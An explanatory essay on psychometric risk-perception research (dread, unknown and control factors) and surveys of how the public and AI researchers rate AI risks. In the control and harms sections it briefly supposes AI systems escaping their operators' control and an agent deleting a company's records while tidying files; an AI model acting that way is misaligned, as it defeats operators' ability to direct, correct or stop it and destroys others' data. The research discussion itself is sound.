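# How Dread, Control and Human Origin Shape Public and Regulatory Responses to AI Risk

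## What dread, control and human origin mean in risk research

Risk perception research is the branch of psychology that studies how risky people think things like reactors, pesticides and car journeys are, and why. It took shape in the 1970s, when nuclear power was becoming a bitter public dispute. Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein, three psychologists in Eugene, Oregon, did much of the founding work. In this literature, a *hazard* is anything that can cause harm, and its *perceived risk* is how risky people say it is. Its *expected harm* is calculated by multiplying the size of each possible harm by its probability and adding the results. Much of the field exists because perceived risk and expected harm differ for some hazards, and they might differ for artificial intelligence (AI) too.

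The best-known example is a table in Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987) showing how four groups ranked 30 activities and technologies by riskiness. Members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, ranked nuclear power first, while experts ranked it 20th. The lay groups also differed on nuclear power, which college students ranked first and the Active Club, a business and professional group, ranked eighth. They agreed on many other items, and all three considered handguns and motor vehicles very risky and vaccinations and home appliances fairly safe. The experts ranked X-rays, surgery, swimming and electric power as riskier than the lay groups did, and police work and mountain climbing as less risky.

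Not knowing how many deaths each hazard causes explains only some of the gap between lay people's risk ratings and experts'. *Rating the Risks* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1979) compared both groups' ratings with the best technical estimates of annual deaths the researchers could find, which covered 25 of the 30 hazards. The correlation with those estimates was 0.92 for the experts (1 would be a perfect match) and between 0.50 and 0.62 for the three lay groups. *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, by the same researchers, points out that when lay people are asked to estimate annual deaths, their answers are somewhat like the technical estimates. But their ratings of "risk" differ from their own estimates of deaths, so lay people and experts were, to some extent, rating different things.

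They also disagreed about facts. When asked about a disastrous year, almost 40 percent of respondents expected nuclear power to kill more than 10,000 people, and over a quarter expected 100,000 or more. The official Reactor Safety Study had put the worst credible accident at 3,300 prompt deaths, with odds of about two million to one against it in a given year. The comparison is a little unfair to the respondents, since "prompt" deaths leave out later cancers. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) also recounts that a later official review found the study had understated its own uncertainty. Still, a belief that reactors may kill 100,000 people is a belief about expected harm, which can be right or wrong, and it differs from disliking death in a reactor accident more than death in a car crash. The rankings alone cannot show how much of the gap comes from each.

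### Asking people instead of reading the record

The research behind these rankings began as a reply to the engineer Chauncey Starr. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), Starr tried to answer the question "How safe is safe enough?" from society's past behaviour. He assumed that society had already arrived, by trial and error, at roughly the best balance of risk and benefit, so accident statistics and benefit figures for existing industries would show how much risk people accept. He inferred that acceptable risk grows with about the cube of the benefit, which means people accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit. He also inferred that people accept roughly a thousand times more risk from voluntary activities than from involuntary ones.

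Inferring preferences from recorded statistics depends on the assumption that a society accepts the dangers it tolerates. It may have tolerated a danger because nobody had noticed it, or because the people exposed had no say. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, named surveys as the alternative, and Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) conducted one in *How safe is safe enough?* Their 76 respondents were members of the Oregon League of Women Voters and members' husbands.

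The respondents judged 30 items, from bicycles and food colouring to handguns and nuclear power. Some judged only each item's benefit to society, and others only the risk of dying from it. They sorted index cards into order, gave the lowest item a 10, and scored the rest against it, so that a 20 meant twice as risky or twice as beneficial. Everyone then marked each item as too risky, acceptable, or safer than it needed to be, and stated the factor by which its risk should change. Finally, they rated the character of each risk on nine scales. They read in the instructions that this was "a difficult, if not impossible, task."

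Half of the judgments were "too risky" and only 40 percent were acceptable, which counts against the idea that society had already found the right balance. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because respondents could ask for more safety without paying for it, although the instructions did define an acceptable level as one where further safety was not worth its price. League members were also a liberal, environmentally minded group. *What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) reports a 2013 repeat of the study with 75 Americans recruited online. This time 66 percent of the judgments were "acceptable" and 26 percent "too risky". Many of the hazards had become safer by then, so the two results do not settle whether society had found the right balance in 1978.

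Researchers kept using this method, called the *psychometric paradigm*, after the argument with Starr ended. They ask people to rate many hazards on set scales, then use statistics to find patterns in the ratings.

### Nine scales and two factors

The nine scales run from 1 to 7. The table describes them in plain words and shows the average ratings that Fox-Glassman and Weber's respondents gave nuclear power and X-rays.

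| Scale | What people judged | Nuclear power | X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntariness | Do people take on the risk by choice (1) or not (7)? | 5.1 | 3.9 |
| Immediacy | Does death or injury come at once (1) or later (7)? | 4.4 | 5.7 |
| Known to the exposed | Do the people at risk know the risk precisely (1) or not (7)? | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| Known to science | Does science know the risk precisely (1) or not (7)? | 2.5 | 2.3 |
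| Control | Can skill or diligence save an exposed person? No (1), yes (7) | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| Newness | Is the risk new (1) or old and familiar (7)? | 3.7 | 4.9 |
| Catastrophe | Does it kill people one at a time (1) or many at once (7)? | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| Dread | Can people think about it calmly (1), or do they dread it in the gut (7)? | 5.3 | 2.5 |
| Severity | If something goes wrong, is it certain not to be fatal (1) or certain to be (7)? | 5.7 | 3.2 |

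Both hazards involve radiation, and respondents thought science understood them about equally well. The hazards' ratings differ most on catastrophe, dread and severity. In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic and colleagues suggested that nuclear power inherited its image from nuclear weapons. That is plausible, but such ratings cannot show where an image came from.

Hazards that people rate as voluntary also tend to get high ratings for control and for being well known. Factor analysis, a statistical procedure, uses this overlap between scales to reduce many scales to a few. The researcher averages everyone's ratings, so that each hazard has nine numbers, and then calculates how closely each pair of scales rises and falls together across the 30 hazards. Scales that move together form a composite measure called a *factor*. A *loading*, between −1 and 1, measures how closely a scale follows a factor,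 and one scale can load on two factors. Each hazard then gets a score on each factor, and the researcher can plot all 30 on a map.

Two factors recur. The *dread factor* usually includes gut-level dread, catastrophic potential, fatality and lack of control. The *unknown factor* includes risks that are new, delayed, unobservable and poorly understood. Researchers choose the names for the groupings the procedure produces, and in 1978 Fischhoff and colleagues used "severity" and "technological risk" instead.

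The dread factor is easily confused with the *dread scale*, which is one of the nine scales. The dread scale is a single question, whether people can think calmly about a hazard or dread it, and is only one component of the factor. For example, in 2013 surgery had the second-highest rating of all 30 hazards on the dread scale (4.6) but one of the lowest for catastrophe (2.3), since operations kill people one at a time. Commercial aviation scored slightly lower than surgery on the dread scale but highest of all on catastrophe, and it came second on the dread factor.

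The characteristics that make up the dread factor also vary between studies. In the 1978 data, the dread scale loaded slightly more on what researchers now call the unknown factor (0.67) than on the dread factor (0.60). Control loaded only weakly on the dread factor (−0.24) but strongly on the unknown factor (−0.83). By 2013, control had a loading of −0.88 on the dread factor, meaning that the less controllable a hazard seemed, the higher it scored. Fox-Glassman and Weber note that their pattern resembles the one Slovic's group found in later studies, but they warn that neither sample is large enough for a proper statistical comparison with 1978. The claim that lack of control is part of dread therefore rests on the later work, with little support from the founding study.

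Averaging also removes the differences between people, so the resulting map shows how hazards differ from one another and shouldn't be read as a description of any one person. When Slovic and colleagues went back to the individual answers of 95 lay people and took one hazard at a time, the links were much weaker. People who dreaded a hazard more were also somewhat more likely to call it risky, but the correlation reached 0.20 for only 13 of the 30 hazards. Noise in individual answers accounts for some of the drop.

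### Who or what is in control

In the psychometric studies, "lack of control" meant that people exposed to a risk could not avoid death or serious injury by their own skill or diligence. For AI, it is useful to define *personal control* somewhat more broadly, as how far an exposed person can avoid the harm by skill, care or choice. The 1978 questionnaire measured this on two scales, control and voluntariness, which usually go together but can differ. Airline passengers mostly choose to fly, and the 2013 respondents rated flying as mostly voluntary, but passengers can do little to avoid harm once they are in the air.

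Society's control over a technology, as distinct from an individual's, means that engineers, companies and regulators understand it well enough to keep it safe and could restrict it if they had to. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania caused no immediate deaths and did not change anyone's personal control, because people living near a reactor already had almost none. Slovic and colleagues argue that the accident mattered because it raised the fear that nuclear technology "was not understood well enough to be adequately under control".

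AI risk research also uses "control" in a third sense, in which "loss of control" means that an AI system acts in ways its own operators can no longer direct, correct or stop. This can vary independently of the other two. A passenger in a driverless taxi has almost no personal control, though the operator may be able to halt the whole fleet and the city may be able to withdraw its licence. Someone who dislikes a chatbot can close it, but no government can recall a model whose files thousands of people have already downloaded. In both cases, the operators may still be able to direct, correct and stop the system they run.

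None of the nine scales measures whether a machine obeys its operators, so a correlation between low personal control and dread is not, on its own, evidence that people will dread an AI system that escapes its operators. They may well dread such a system, but researchers would have to ask them to find out.

### Human origin, intention and autonomy

The *human-origin effect* is the tendency to judge the same harm worse when people caused it than when nature did. Testing for it requires comparing the same harm with human and natural causes. The 1978 study could not do this because all 30 of its items were human activities or technologies.

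A hazard can have a human origin without anyone intending harm. For example, a congressional committee attributed the 1976 collapse of the Teton Dam to the unwarranted confidence of the dam's engineers. In 1982, by contrast, someone deliberately poisoned packets of the painkiller Tylenol.

The nine scales may miss something about intention. The psychologists Johnson and Tversky, whose work Slovic and colleagues describe, had people rate 18 hazards, including diseases and natural hazards, and the ratings produced a map much like the earlier ones. But when people judged which hazards were alike, they put homicide close to war and terrorism, although its ratings were very different. Intention is an obvious possible explanation, but judgments of likeness can also follow features that have no bearing on risk. In another study, people judged nuclear power similar to other electric power, possibly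 just because both make electricity.

*AI autonomy* is how far an AI system chooses its own actions without a person directing each step. Even a highly autonomous system has a human origin, because people build and release it, and people may also intend what it does. A fraudster who uses a program to clone a voice acts intentionally, though the program needs very little autonomy. An agent that deletes a company's records while tidying its files has a good deal of autonomy and produces a result nobody intended.

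### The harms in question

"AI risk" covers harms that would fall in quite different places on a psychometric map. The everyday harms include job loss and discrimination, such as when a hiring program marks down applicants from one group. These harms affect people one at a time, and a rejected applicant may never learn that software made the decision. The original method also suits them poorly, because the 1978 respondents judged the risk of dying, and losing a job rarely leads to death.

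Accidents, such as a driverless car striking a pedestrian or medical software recommending the wrong dose, are closer to what the early studies measured. Misuse involves someone who intends harm, for example by committing fraud, launching a cyberattack or building a weapon.

In a catastrophic loss of control, AI systems that nobody can stop do harm on a vast scale. The probability of this, like that of a reactor disaster in the 1970s, has to be estimated from theory and judgment because there is no series of past cases to count. The physicist John Holdren, quoted in Slovic and colleagues' *Facts vs. Fears*, argued that with systems as complex as reactors, a serious mistake in the safety analysis is likely enough to make the tiny computed probabilities meaningless. The experts of 1979 in effect ranked hazards by annual deaths. They would have no such figure for an AI catastrophe that has not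 happened.

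## How well dread and unfamiliarity predict what people fear

A hazard's position on a psychometric map helps forecasting only if it correlates with something else, such as how risky people say the hazard is or how strictly they want governments to regulate it. Slovic's group tested this with many more hazards than the original 30. The map in *Perception of risk* shows 81 of them, from caffeine and trampolines to nerve gas accidents, and uses ratings of 18 characteristics instead of nine.

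The dread and unknown factors appeared again. With more characteristics available, the dread factor also covered whether a risk threatens future generations, is growing, or is hard to reduce, and whether the people who bear it are the ones who benefit. DNA technology and radioactive waste scored high on both factors. People found microwave ovens and water chlorination unfamiliar but did not much dread them. They dreaded nerve gas and large dams, which were more familiar to them. Bicycles and power mowers scored low on both factors.

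Dread predicted lay people's responses to hazards better than unfamiliarity did. Slovic and colleagues report that the higher a hazard scored on dread, the riskier people thought it was, the more they wanted its risk reduced, and the more strictly they wanted it regulated. Experts' risk judgments were much less closely related to the two factors, apparently because experts relied mostly on annual deaths.

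The link between dread and perceived risk is close to circular. Someone who says that a risk is growing, hard to reduce and a threat to future generations is unlikely to then call it small. The finding about regulation is more informative, since people can think an activity such as mountain climbing is dangerous without wanting a law against it. But respondents gave up nothing by asking for strict rules on a questionnaire, and their answers don't show what any legislature did.

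In a smaller set of ratings, covering 95 lay people and the original 30 hazards, Slovic and colleagues found that average perceived risk had a correlation of 0.71 with severity and 0.68 with the dread scale, but only 0.30 with catastrophe. Its correlations with control, voluntariness and newness were within 0.1 of zero.

That result fits poorly with the idea that people fear what they can't control, but it doesn't refute it. Motorcycles, smoking and handguns were among the riskiest items on the list, and people also see them as familiar and fairly controllable. Their high death tolls could easily hide an effect of control. Hazards such as handguns and food colouring differ in dozens of ways, so isolating the effect of one feature takes an experiment that changes only that feature.

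### Dread without deaths

Regression, a statistical technique, can partly separate the effects of different characteristics by estimating how much each contributes when the others stay the same. Gregory and Mendelsohn (1993), in *Perceived Risk, Dread, and Benefits*, applied it to ratings that Slovic's group had collected in 1978 and 1979, when 175 people judged 90 hazards. They excluded six items, including warfare and terrorism, that were not products, technologies or consumer activities.

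Their nine variables accounted for 82 percent of the variance (a measure of spread) in average perceived risk and 75 percent of the variance on the dread scale. Threat to future generations was the strongest predictor of both, though this might partly be a product of the questionnaire. When other researchers, Earle and Lindell, asked open-ended questions about hazardous industrial facilities, their respondents never mentioned future generations.

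Gregory and Mendelsohn found that newness and involuntary exposure were each associated with more dread on their own, but neither helped predict dread once they accounted for the other characteristics. An involuntary risk may worry people mainly because someone else gets the benefit. They did not test the effect of control because they considered it a property of the hazard that a risk manager can do little to change.

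The number of deaths that people expected in an average year was the second-best predictor of perceived risk, but it had almost no relation to dread. Gregory and Mendelsohn concluded that making a technology statistically safer might do little to reduce dread or win public support. Their robustness check weakens this conclusion. When they sorted the ratings into three levels, with ten deaths or fewer as low and a hundred or more as high, expected deaths did predict dread, though much less strongly than they predicted perceived risk. Dread therefore seems to be weakly related to expected deaths.

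Other things equal, people also gave lower risk and dread ratings to things they enjoyed, and somewhat lower ratings to things that were good for the economy. If people lower their risk ratings because of benefits, a regulator who weighs those ratings against the benefits will count some of the benefits twice.

### Thirty-five years later

Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the 1978 study with the original 30 hazards and nine scales, and found that the order of the hazards had barely changed. The rank correlation between the two sets of risk ratings was 0.83, which is high for two such different groups of respondents. Rank correlation compares positions in the list and ignores the sizes of the ratings.

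Two factors accounted for 84 percent of the variance in the nine scales, with 47 percent for the unknown factor and 37 percent for the dread factor. The 84 percent measures how well the two factors summarize the nine scales, not how well they predict perceived risk. They accounted for about 60 percent of the variance in perceived risk.

Dread and unfamiliarity also had opposite relationships with perceived risk. A hazard that scored one point higher on the dread factor had a perceived risk about 4.4 points higher, but one that scored a point higher on the unknown factor had a perceived risk about 4.5 points lower. (The hazards' average risk ratings ran from 17 to 77.) Less familiar hazards were therefore seen as less risky, although this research is usually summarized as showing that people fear both the dreaded and the unknown.

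The list contains many old, well-understood and deadly hazards, such as handguns, smoking and motor vehicles, and many obscure but mild ones, such as food colouring, so it doesn't follow that people find unfamiliar things reassuring. In the 2013 data, hazards that scored high on the unknown factor also tended to be ones that people thought were unlikely to be fatal. When Fox-Glassman and Weber used the nine scales separately, two parts of the unknown factor had opposite associations with perceived risk, which was higher for newer hazards and lower for hazards that were poorly understood by the people exposed to them.

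The same calculation linked more control with *more* perceived risk. But it used only 30 hazards and nine heavily overlapping scales, so its estimates are too fragile to support a theory of control.

In 1978, nuclear power was an outlier on both factors. By 2013 it had dropped to tenth of 30 on the unknown factor, but it still had the highest score on the dread scale and the second-highest perceived risk, behind handguns. The two samples differ too much for a precise comparison, but they offer little evidence that decades of familiarity alone make a dreaded technology acceptable.

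### From perceived risk to acceptable risk

Saying that something is risky and wanting something done about it are different judgments, and the 1978 method kept them apart. The researchers divided the risk rating by the *adjustment factor*, which is how many times safer respondents said the hazard would have to be:

acceptable risk = perceived risk ÷ adjustment factor

Suppose people rate the risk of electric scooters at 60 and say that scooters should be three times safer. The factor is 3, so the acceptable risk is 60 ÷ 3 = 20. If they rate garden trampolines at 20 and say that these could be twice as risky before anyone needed to act, the factor is ½ and the acceptable risk is 20 ÷ ½ = 40. A factor of 1 means that people would leave things as they are. People can therefore rate two hazards as equally risky but want much more action on one than on the other.

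In the early studies, people mostly wanted larger reductions in the risks they perceived as greater. Slovic and colleagues put the correlation between average perceived risk and desired risk reduction at 0.81, but Fox-Glassman and Weber found almost no relation in 2013. They suggested that a shift on one scale might help explain this, since their respondents largely agreed that science understands the risks of all 30 hazards very well.

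A data error probably explains the missing correlation with perceived risk. The published factors for individual hazards look misaligned with their labels. Respondents apparently wanted skiing to be 12.1 times safer but were content with smoking as it is, at 1.0. If the factors are misaligned, that alone would remove the correlation. Neither the factors nor the acceptable-risk figures that Fox-Glassman and Weber calculated from them can support any conclusion.

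### A thousand hazards

With only thirty hazards, all chosen by the researchers, a handful of odd items can change the result. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024), in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, addressed this by collecting the Basel Risk Norms, a set of ratings of 1,004 hazards, including vaccination, nuclear energy and artificial intelligence. To build the list, they started from more than 10,000 common nouns and verbs and used human voters and a measure of similarity in meaning to pick out those that could count as risks.

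The two kinds of rating also came from different people. One group of 1,506 judged how risky or safe each item was, and another 2,360 people rated the nine characteristics. In the earlier work, a respondent who felt uneasy about pesticides might have marked them high on everything. Using separate groups removes that problem, but an unease shared by the whole population could still affect both sets of ratings.

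The nine scales explained 81.8 percent of the variance in the average risk ratings. Hussain and colleagues obtained this figure by repeatedly fitting their formula to most of the hazards and then predicting the ratings of the rest. This is a harder test than the 2013 study's, which used the same 30 hazards for both fitting and evaluation.

The two-factor picture did less well, because unfamiliarity hardly formed a separate dimension among a thousand hazards. Hussain and colleagues used a method related to factor analysis that builds composite measures one after another, each capturing as much of the remaining variance as possible. The first composite was mostly dread and fatality, and by itself had a correlation of 0.82 with perceived risk, accounting for about two thirds of its variance. The second captured only slightly more of the variance in the ratings than the third, fourth or fifth.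 Newness and being unknown to exposed people were at least as closely related to the first composite as to the second.

The nine scales also missed some of what predicts perceived risk. Hussain and colleagues built a rival prediction from *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent a word's meaning. They calculated these from large bodies of text and from word associations, the words people say first when they hear a cue. The best combination of embeddings predicted perceived risk almost as well as the nine scales (79.4 percent), without asking anyone about dread or control. Adding the word associations to the nine scales raised the figure to 91 percent. Part of the gain came from words' emotional tone, and part from how common or familiar they are.

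This fits the view that average risk ratings largely reflect what a word brings to mind. The method might also have produced this result, because respondents saw one or two words with no context. "Surgery" could mean a mole removal or a heart transplant, and a person with no other information will probably answer from the word's associations.

### Averages and individuals

These percentages all describe averages, and the Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg argued that the averages make the theory look far better than it is. *A Discussion of the Limitations of the Psychometric and Cultural Theory Approaches* says the model explains only about 20 percent of the variance in perceived risk, and calls its larger claims "a statistical illusion". Times Higher Education's *Signed-up members of the at-risk register* gives the same figure for individuals' risk ratings, and perhaps 15 percent for how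 far they tolerate a risk or want it reduced. It also argues that neither newness nor dread is the most important factor, and that opposition to nuclear waste sites comes mostly from a sense that the hazard is unnatural.

An invented example shows how both sets of figures can be right. Four people rate three hazards from 1 to 7, first for dread and then for risk.

| | Bicycles (dread, risk) | Surgery (dread, risk) | Reactors (dread, risk) |
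|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5, 5 | 6, 6 | 7, 7 |
| Ben | 5, 1 | 6, 2 | 7, 3 |
| Carla | 1, 5 | 2, 6 | 3, 7 |
| Dev | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 3, 3 |
| **Average** | **3, 3** | **4, 4** | **5, 5** |

The average dread and risk ratings in the bottom row rise together in a straight line, so their correlation is 1. For reactors alone, Ana and Ben both report high dread (7), but Ana thinks reactors are very risky and Ben doesn't. Carla and Dev don't dread reactors much, and they disagree about the risk in the same way. The correlation across the four people is therefore 0, and knowing how much someone dreads reactors doesn't help predict how risky they think reactors are. Across all 12 pairs of ratings, the correlation is 0.14, and dread explains only 2 percent of the variance in risk.

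Real data show a milder version of this. When Slovic and colleagues compared individuals, the correlation between dread and perceived risk fell from 0.68 to an average of 0.19, and the correlation between severity and perceived risk fell from 0.71 to 0.26. The correlation between perceived risk and wanting the risk reduced fell less, from 0.81 to 0.43. So people who think a hazard is risky do tend to want the risk reduced, but their ratings of its dread and severity are weak predictors of how risky they think it is.

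Averages can also hide opposite ways of thinking. In 1983 work that Slovic and colleagues describe, Tiemann and Tiemann sorted people by how they related risk to benefit. Some saw the same activities as both risky and highly beneficial, while others thought that whatever was beneficial was also safe. These patterns could cancel out when averaged, which may be one reason the 2013 averages for risk and benefit show no relation.

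### The defenders' reply

Defenders of the method answer that individual ratings contain a lot of noise. People make careless mistakes, and some avoid the ends of a scale. Averaging cancels out much of this noise. If half the variance in individual answers were noise, for example, even a perfect theory could explain only the other half, and Sjöberg's 20 percent would be two fifths of the explainable variance.

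Slovic and colleagues add that a correlation can appear only if people's answers differ. If everyone in a sample dreads nuclear power equally, dread can't explain why some of them think it riskier than others do, even if dread is the reason they all think it risky. Gardner and colleagues, whose 1982 study they cite, therefore looked for people who would disagree. Their 367 respondents included environmental campaigners, car-wash attendants and nuclear engineers, and many of the relationships from studies that averaged people's ratings reappeared among individuals.

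Bronfman, Cifuentes and colleagues (2007), in *Accounting for Variation in the Explanatory Power of the Psychometric Paradigm*, accept that averaging inflates the relationships. But they point out that most studies without averaging had also changed the question, from why some *hazards* seem riskier than others to why some *people* see more risk than others. A drop in explained variance in those studies could come from either change.

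Read along the rows instead of down the columns, the invented table shows dread and risk rising together for all four people. Ben gives low risk ratings in general, but he still rates reactors above surgery and surgery above bicycles on both scales. The theory was meant to explain differences between hazards, and it does so for every person in the table. Real people's answers are less consistent, and a large group whose answers were mostly noise around a weak shared tendency could produce the same averages. *Participant-focused analysis* (2008), however, provides evidence that the usual factors explain more about individual participants than researchers had thought.

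The defenders seem right that 20 percent is an unfair score for a theory about hazards, but Sjöberg is right that an 80 percent score for averages does little to explain why one neighbour campaigns against a power station and another doesn't mind it.

### Control moves around

Control was only weakly tied to the dread factor in 1978 but strongly tied to it by 2013. *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that control always belongs to the same factor. The study used the same nine measures for Americans' perceptions of COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines against each. Catastrophic impact, dread and fatal consequences consistently belonged to the dread factor, and being unknown to the public and to scientists consistently belonged to the unknown factor. But for two of the four topics, lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a separate third factor.

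The same split may not appear for other technologies, because diseases and vaccines are a narrow set and vaccine mandates had made voluntariness a political issue. Still, the split means that a high score on "dread" doesn't show whether control matters for a particular hazard, so control has to be measured separately.

### What the ratings can forecast

The model works best for predicting a large group's average opinion about many different hazards. Given good ratings of a new hazard on the nine scales, it should predict roughly where the public will rank that hazard among others. A pollster could also find this out by asking people how risky they think the hazard is, so the scales are more helpful for showing why people rate a hazard as they do. For instance, people see both nuclear power and smoking as high-risk, but they think of a reactor accident, unlike smoking, as killing many people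 at once.

It is also reasonable to predict that people will want stricter rules for hazards they dread, though the evidence is older and comes mainly from averages of Americans' opinions. Unfamiliarity predicts responses much less well. It lowered perceived risk in 2013, added nothing in Gregory and Mendelsohn's analysis, and was hard to distinguish from dread in the Basel data, so opposition to a new technology may not fade as people get used to it. Unfamiliarity is better at predicting which accidents people will take as warnings.

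None of these studies changed a feature of a hazard to test whether people's opinions of it would change. Their correlations therefore can't show whether adding an emergency stop button to driverless taxis, which would give passengers more control, would make passengers think the taxis are less risky.

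## Where people place AI among other dangers

Researchers often assume that the public finds AI both dreadful and unfamiliar, which would put it near radioactive waste and DNA technology on Slovic's map. In *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, for example, Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026) call AI "prototypically high in novelty and low in perceived controllability". That may be true, but the survey they used covered specific concerns, trust and regulation, not how new or controllable AI seemed to respondents.

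Most surveys about AI measure how worried people are, which reveals little about AI's position on the map of perceived risks, since people also worry about familiar hazards such as smoking.

### AI on the classic scales

At least two studies have asked people to rate AI on scales derived from the 1978 questionnaire. Hussain and colleagues included AI among their 1,004 hazards, but their article analyses the hazards together and does not discuss the ratings for AI. Those ratings would also be a poor guide to current opinion, because the researchers finished collecting them on 10 October 2022, before ChatGPT came out, when few respondents could have used a similar chatbot.

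In April 2025, Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues asked 300 Italian workers, about half of them in IT, to rate seven digital hazards, including AI, for *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Respondents first rated each hazard's overall risk from 1 to 7, then rated it on nine scales. The researchers averaged five of the scales into a dread score, which covered whether the harm is uncontrollable, terrifying, fatal and involuntary, and whether many people face it. The other four made up an unknown score, which covered whether the effects are delayed, whether the risk is new, and whether workers and experts understand it.

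| Hazard | Overall risk | Dread | Unknown | Correlation of risk with dread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | 6.27 | 4.73 | 2.99 | 0.32 |
| Online identity theft | 6.28 | 4.60 | 3.36 | 0.40 |
| Theft of login details | 6.34 | 4.47 | 2.89 | 0.30 |
| Generative AI | 3.94 | 4.39 | 4.50 | 0.47 |
| Sharing information on social media | 5.35 | 4.26 | 3.56 | 0.26 |
| Phishing | 6.14 | 4.25 | 2.69 | 0.44 |
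| Internet browsing | 3.38 | 3.73 | 3.15 | 0.42 |

AI had the highest unknown score, almost a full point above the next hazard, but ranked fourth on dread. Carbone and colleagues place it in the "high-dread and high-unknown quadrant" of their map, although its dread score of 4.39 is only a little above the scale's midpoint of 4, and people dreaded malware more. The study therefore gives good evidence that people find AI unfamiliar but rather weak evidence that they dread it.

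Even AI's dread score of 4.39 is hard to interpret, because the article does not report the score's components separately. Respondents may have found AI somewhat terrifying, or they may have found it fairly mild but thought that nearly everyone is exposed to it and that few people chose to be.

AI's overall risk rating was the second lowest of the seven hazards, but the comparison is a little unfair. Malware, phishing and theft are harms by definition, whereas the questionnaire described generative AI as technology that creates text, images or videos, with ChatGPT as an example. That describes a useful tool that can also do harm, like browsing, which scored lower, and social media, which scored higher. The description didn't mention systems that act on their own, so someone who dreads an AI that escapes its operators could reasonably have given ChatGPT a low score. Because all seven hazards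 were digital, the study can't show how people rate AI against reactors or pesticides.

The correlations in the last column compare individuals, which makes them a harder test than the averages. People who dreaded AI more tended to think it riskier. The correlation of 0.47 means that dread accounted for about 22 percent of the variance in perceived risk, close to the 20 percent that Sjöberg gave for the psychometric model in general. The unknown score, which most set AI apart from the other hazards, had almost no relation to how risky people thought AI was (−0.05).

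Technical experience did not make AI feel familiar. Carbone and colleagues sorted their respondents into four groups based on their answers. In the group that found digital threats most familiar, 78 percent of members worked in IT. This group gave AI a score of 4.07 for how unknown it seemed, compared with 1.98 to 2.93 for the other six hazards. One of the scales asked whether experts understand the risk, and people who follow AI closely may have good reason to think that experts don't. The four groups overlap heavily, with an average silhouette width (a measure of separation with a maximum of 1) of only 0.10, so they are better read as ranges on a continuum than as distinct types of people.

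### Seventy-one things AI might do

AI may be too broad to have a single position on a risk map. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) broke it into 71 short statements about what AI might do or cause in the next decade. The 1,100 respondents, chosen to match the German population, each rated 15 of the statements for likelihood, personal risk, usefulness, and whether the development was positive or negative overall. The study builds on the psychometric tradition but did not measure dread, newness or control, so it can't show whether AI scores high on the two classic factors.

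Respondents' ratings of AI risk varied widely with what they were asked to imagine. On a scale from −100 to +100, they gave the highest risk ratings to criminals misusing AI (68.4), AI supervising people's private lives (67.1) and AI determining warfare (66.4). AI being humorous received the lowest, at −22.5. The average across all the statements was 34.7, though a list with more about medicine and less about warfare would have produced a lower figure.

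Respondents' views of AI also depended on how useful they thought it would be. When Brauner and colleagues used perceived risk and usefulness together to predict how positively people saw each development, usefulness had a weight of 0.67 and risk a weight of −0.49. (The abstract gives slightly different figures, but usefulness still has the larger weight.) Together, the two accounted for about 96 percent of the variance in how positively the developments were rated on average.

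These numbers probably overstate how much usefulness matters. Asking whether something is useful is very close to asking whether it is positive, and the averages for the two questions had a correlation of 0.90. Still, risk mattered a good deal, and a theory based only on a technology's frightening features will leave much unexplained about why people approve of AI diagnosing diseases and disapprove of AI deciding about their deaths.

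The riskier a development seemed, the less useful people thought it was, with a correlation of −0.52. Researchers have found the same pattern for many other technologies. One explanation is the *affect heuristic*, which means judging both risks and benefits by whether the thing feels good or bad. But some developments may really be both riskier and less useful than others, so the correlation alone does not show that people were judging by feeling. One exception to the pattern was AI making valuable works of art, which people thought was fairly safe but quite useless.

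### AI researchers and the public

*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same group, compared these ratings with those of 119 academics who work on AI. The public sample was the same 1,100 Germans, so the study does not independently confirm the earlier results. The averages below use the same scale, from −100 to +100.

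| Average rating of the 71 statements | AI researchers | German public |
|---|---|---|
| Likely within ten years | 25.2 | 12.7 |
| Risky | 19.3 | 34.7 |
| Useful | 15.3 | −5.2 |
| Positive overall | −4.0 | −19.7 |

The researchers saw less risk and more benefit in AI than the public did, and they gave risk less weight in their overall judgment. Usefulness had about three times as much influence as risk on how positively the researchers saw AI, and about twice as much for the public.

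The correlation between individuals' average ratings of risk and usefulness was also stronger among the public (−0.64) than among the researchers (−0.30). This would be expected if lay people relied more on a general feeling about AI and researchers judged risk and usefulness separately. The researchers' correlation is much less certain because it is based on only 119 people.

The gap between researchers and the public may not come from expertise alone. Most of the roughly 450 researchers invited did not take part. Those who did were 78 percent men and had a median age of 36.5, compared with 51 for the public. Older people in the German sample tended to see AI as riskier. People who have built a career on AI may also have a professional reason to think well of it.

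Brauner and colleagues found that AI researchers are calmer than the public. Their results do not show which group is closer to the truth, because the study had no estimates of expected harm to compare with either group's ratings. Slovic's group had such estimates for its 1979 comparison of experts and lay people.

The two groups also disagreed about what AI was likely to do. The public thought it more likely than the researchers did that AI would destroy humanity, that humans would lose control of it and that it would make people lonely. The researchers thought it more likely that AI would improve health and that it would favour certain groups of people. The German ratings date from 2024 or earlier, so they may not reflect current expectations of what AI will soon be able to do.

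### Extinction and everyday harms

Of the 71 German statements, people rated those about crime, surveillance and warfare as most risky to themselves, above "AI will destroy humanity". This suggests that dread is not the main source of concern about AI. If it were, extinction ought to worry people most, because it would kill everyone without their having chosen it and leave no future generations.

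The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in total for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They showed participants news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its present harms, or stressed its benefits. Participants were much more concerned about present harms, such as bias, than about extinction. In a 2023 US survey by Elsey and Moss, described by Brauner and colleagues, most people also worried more about concrete problems such as job loss than about existential risk.

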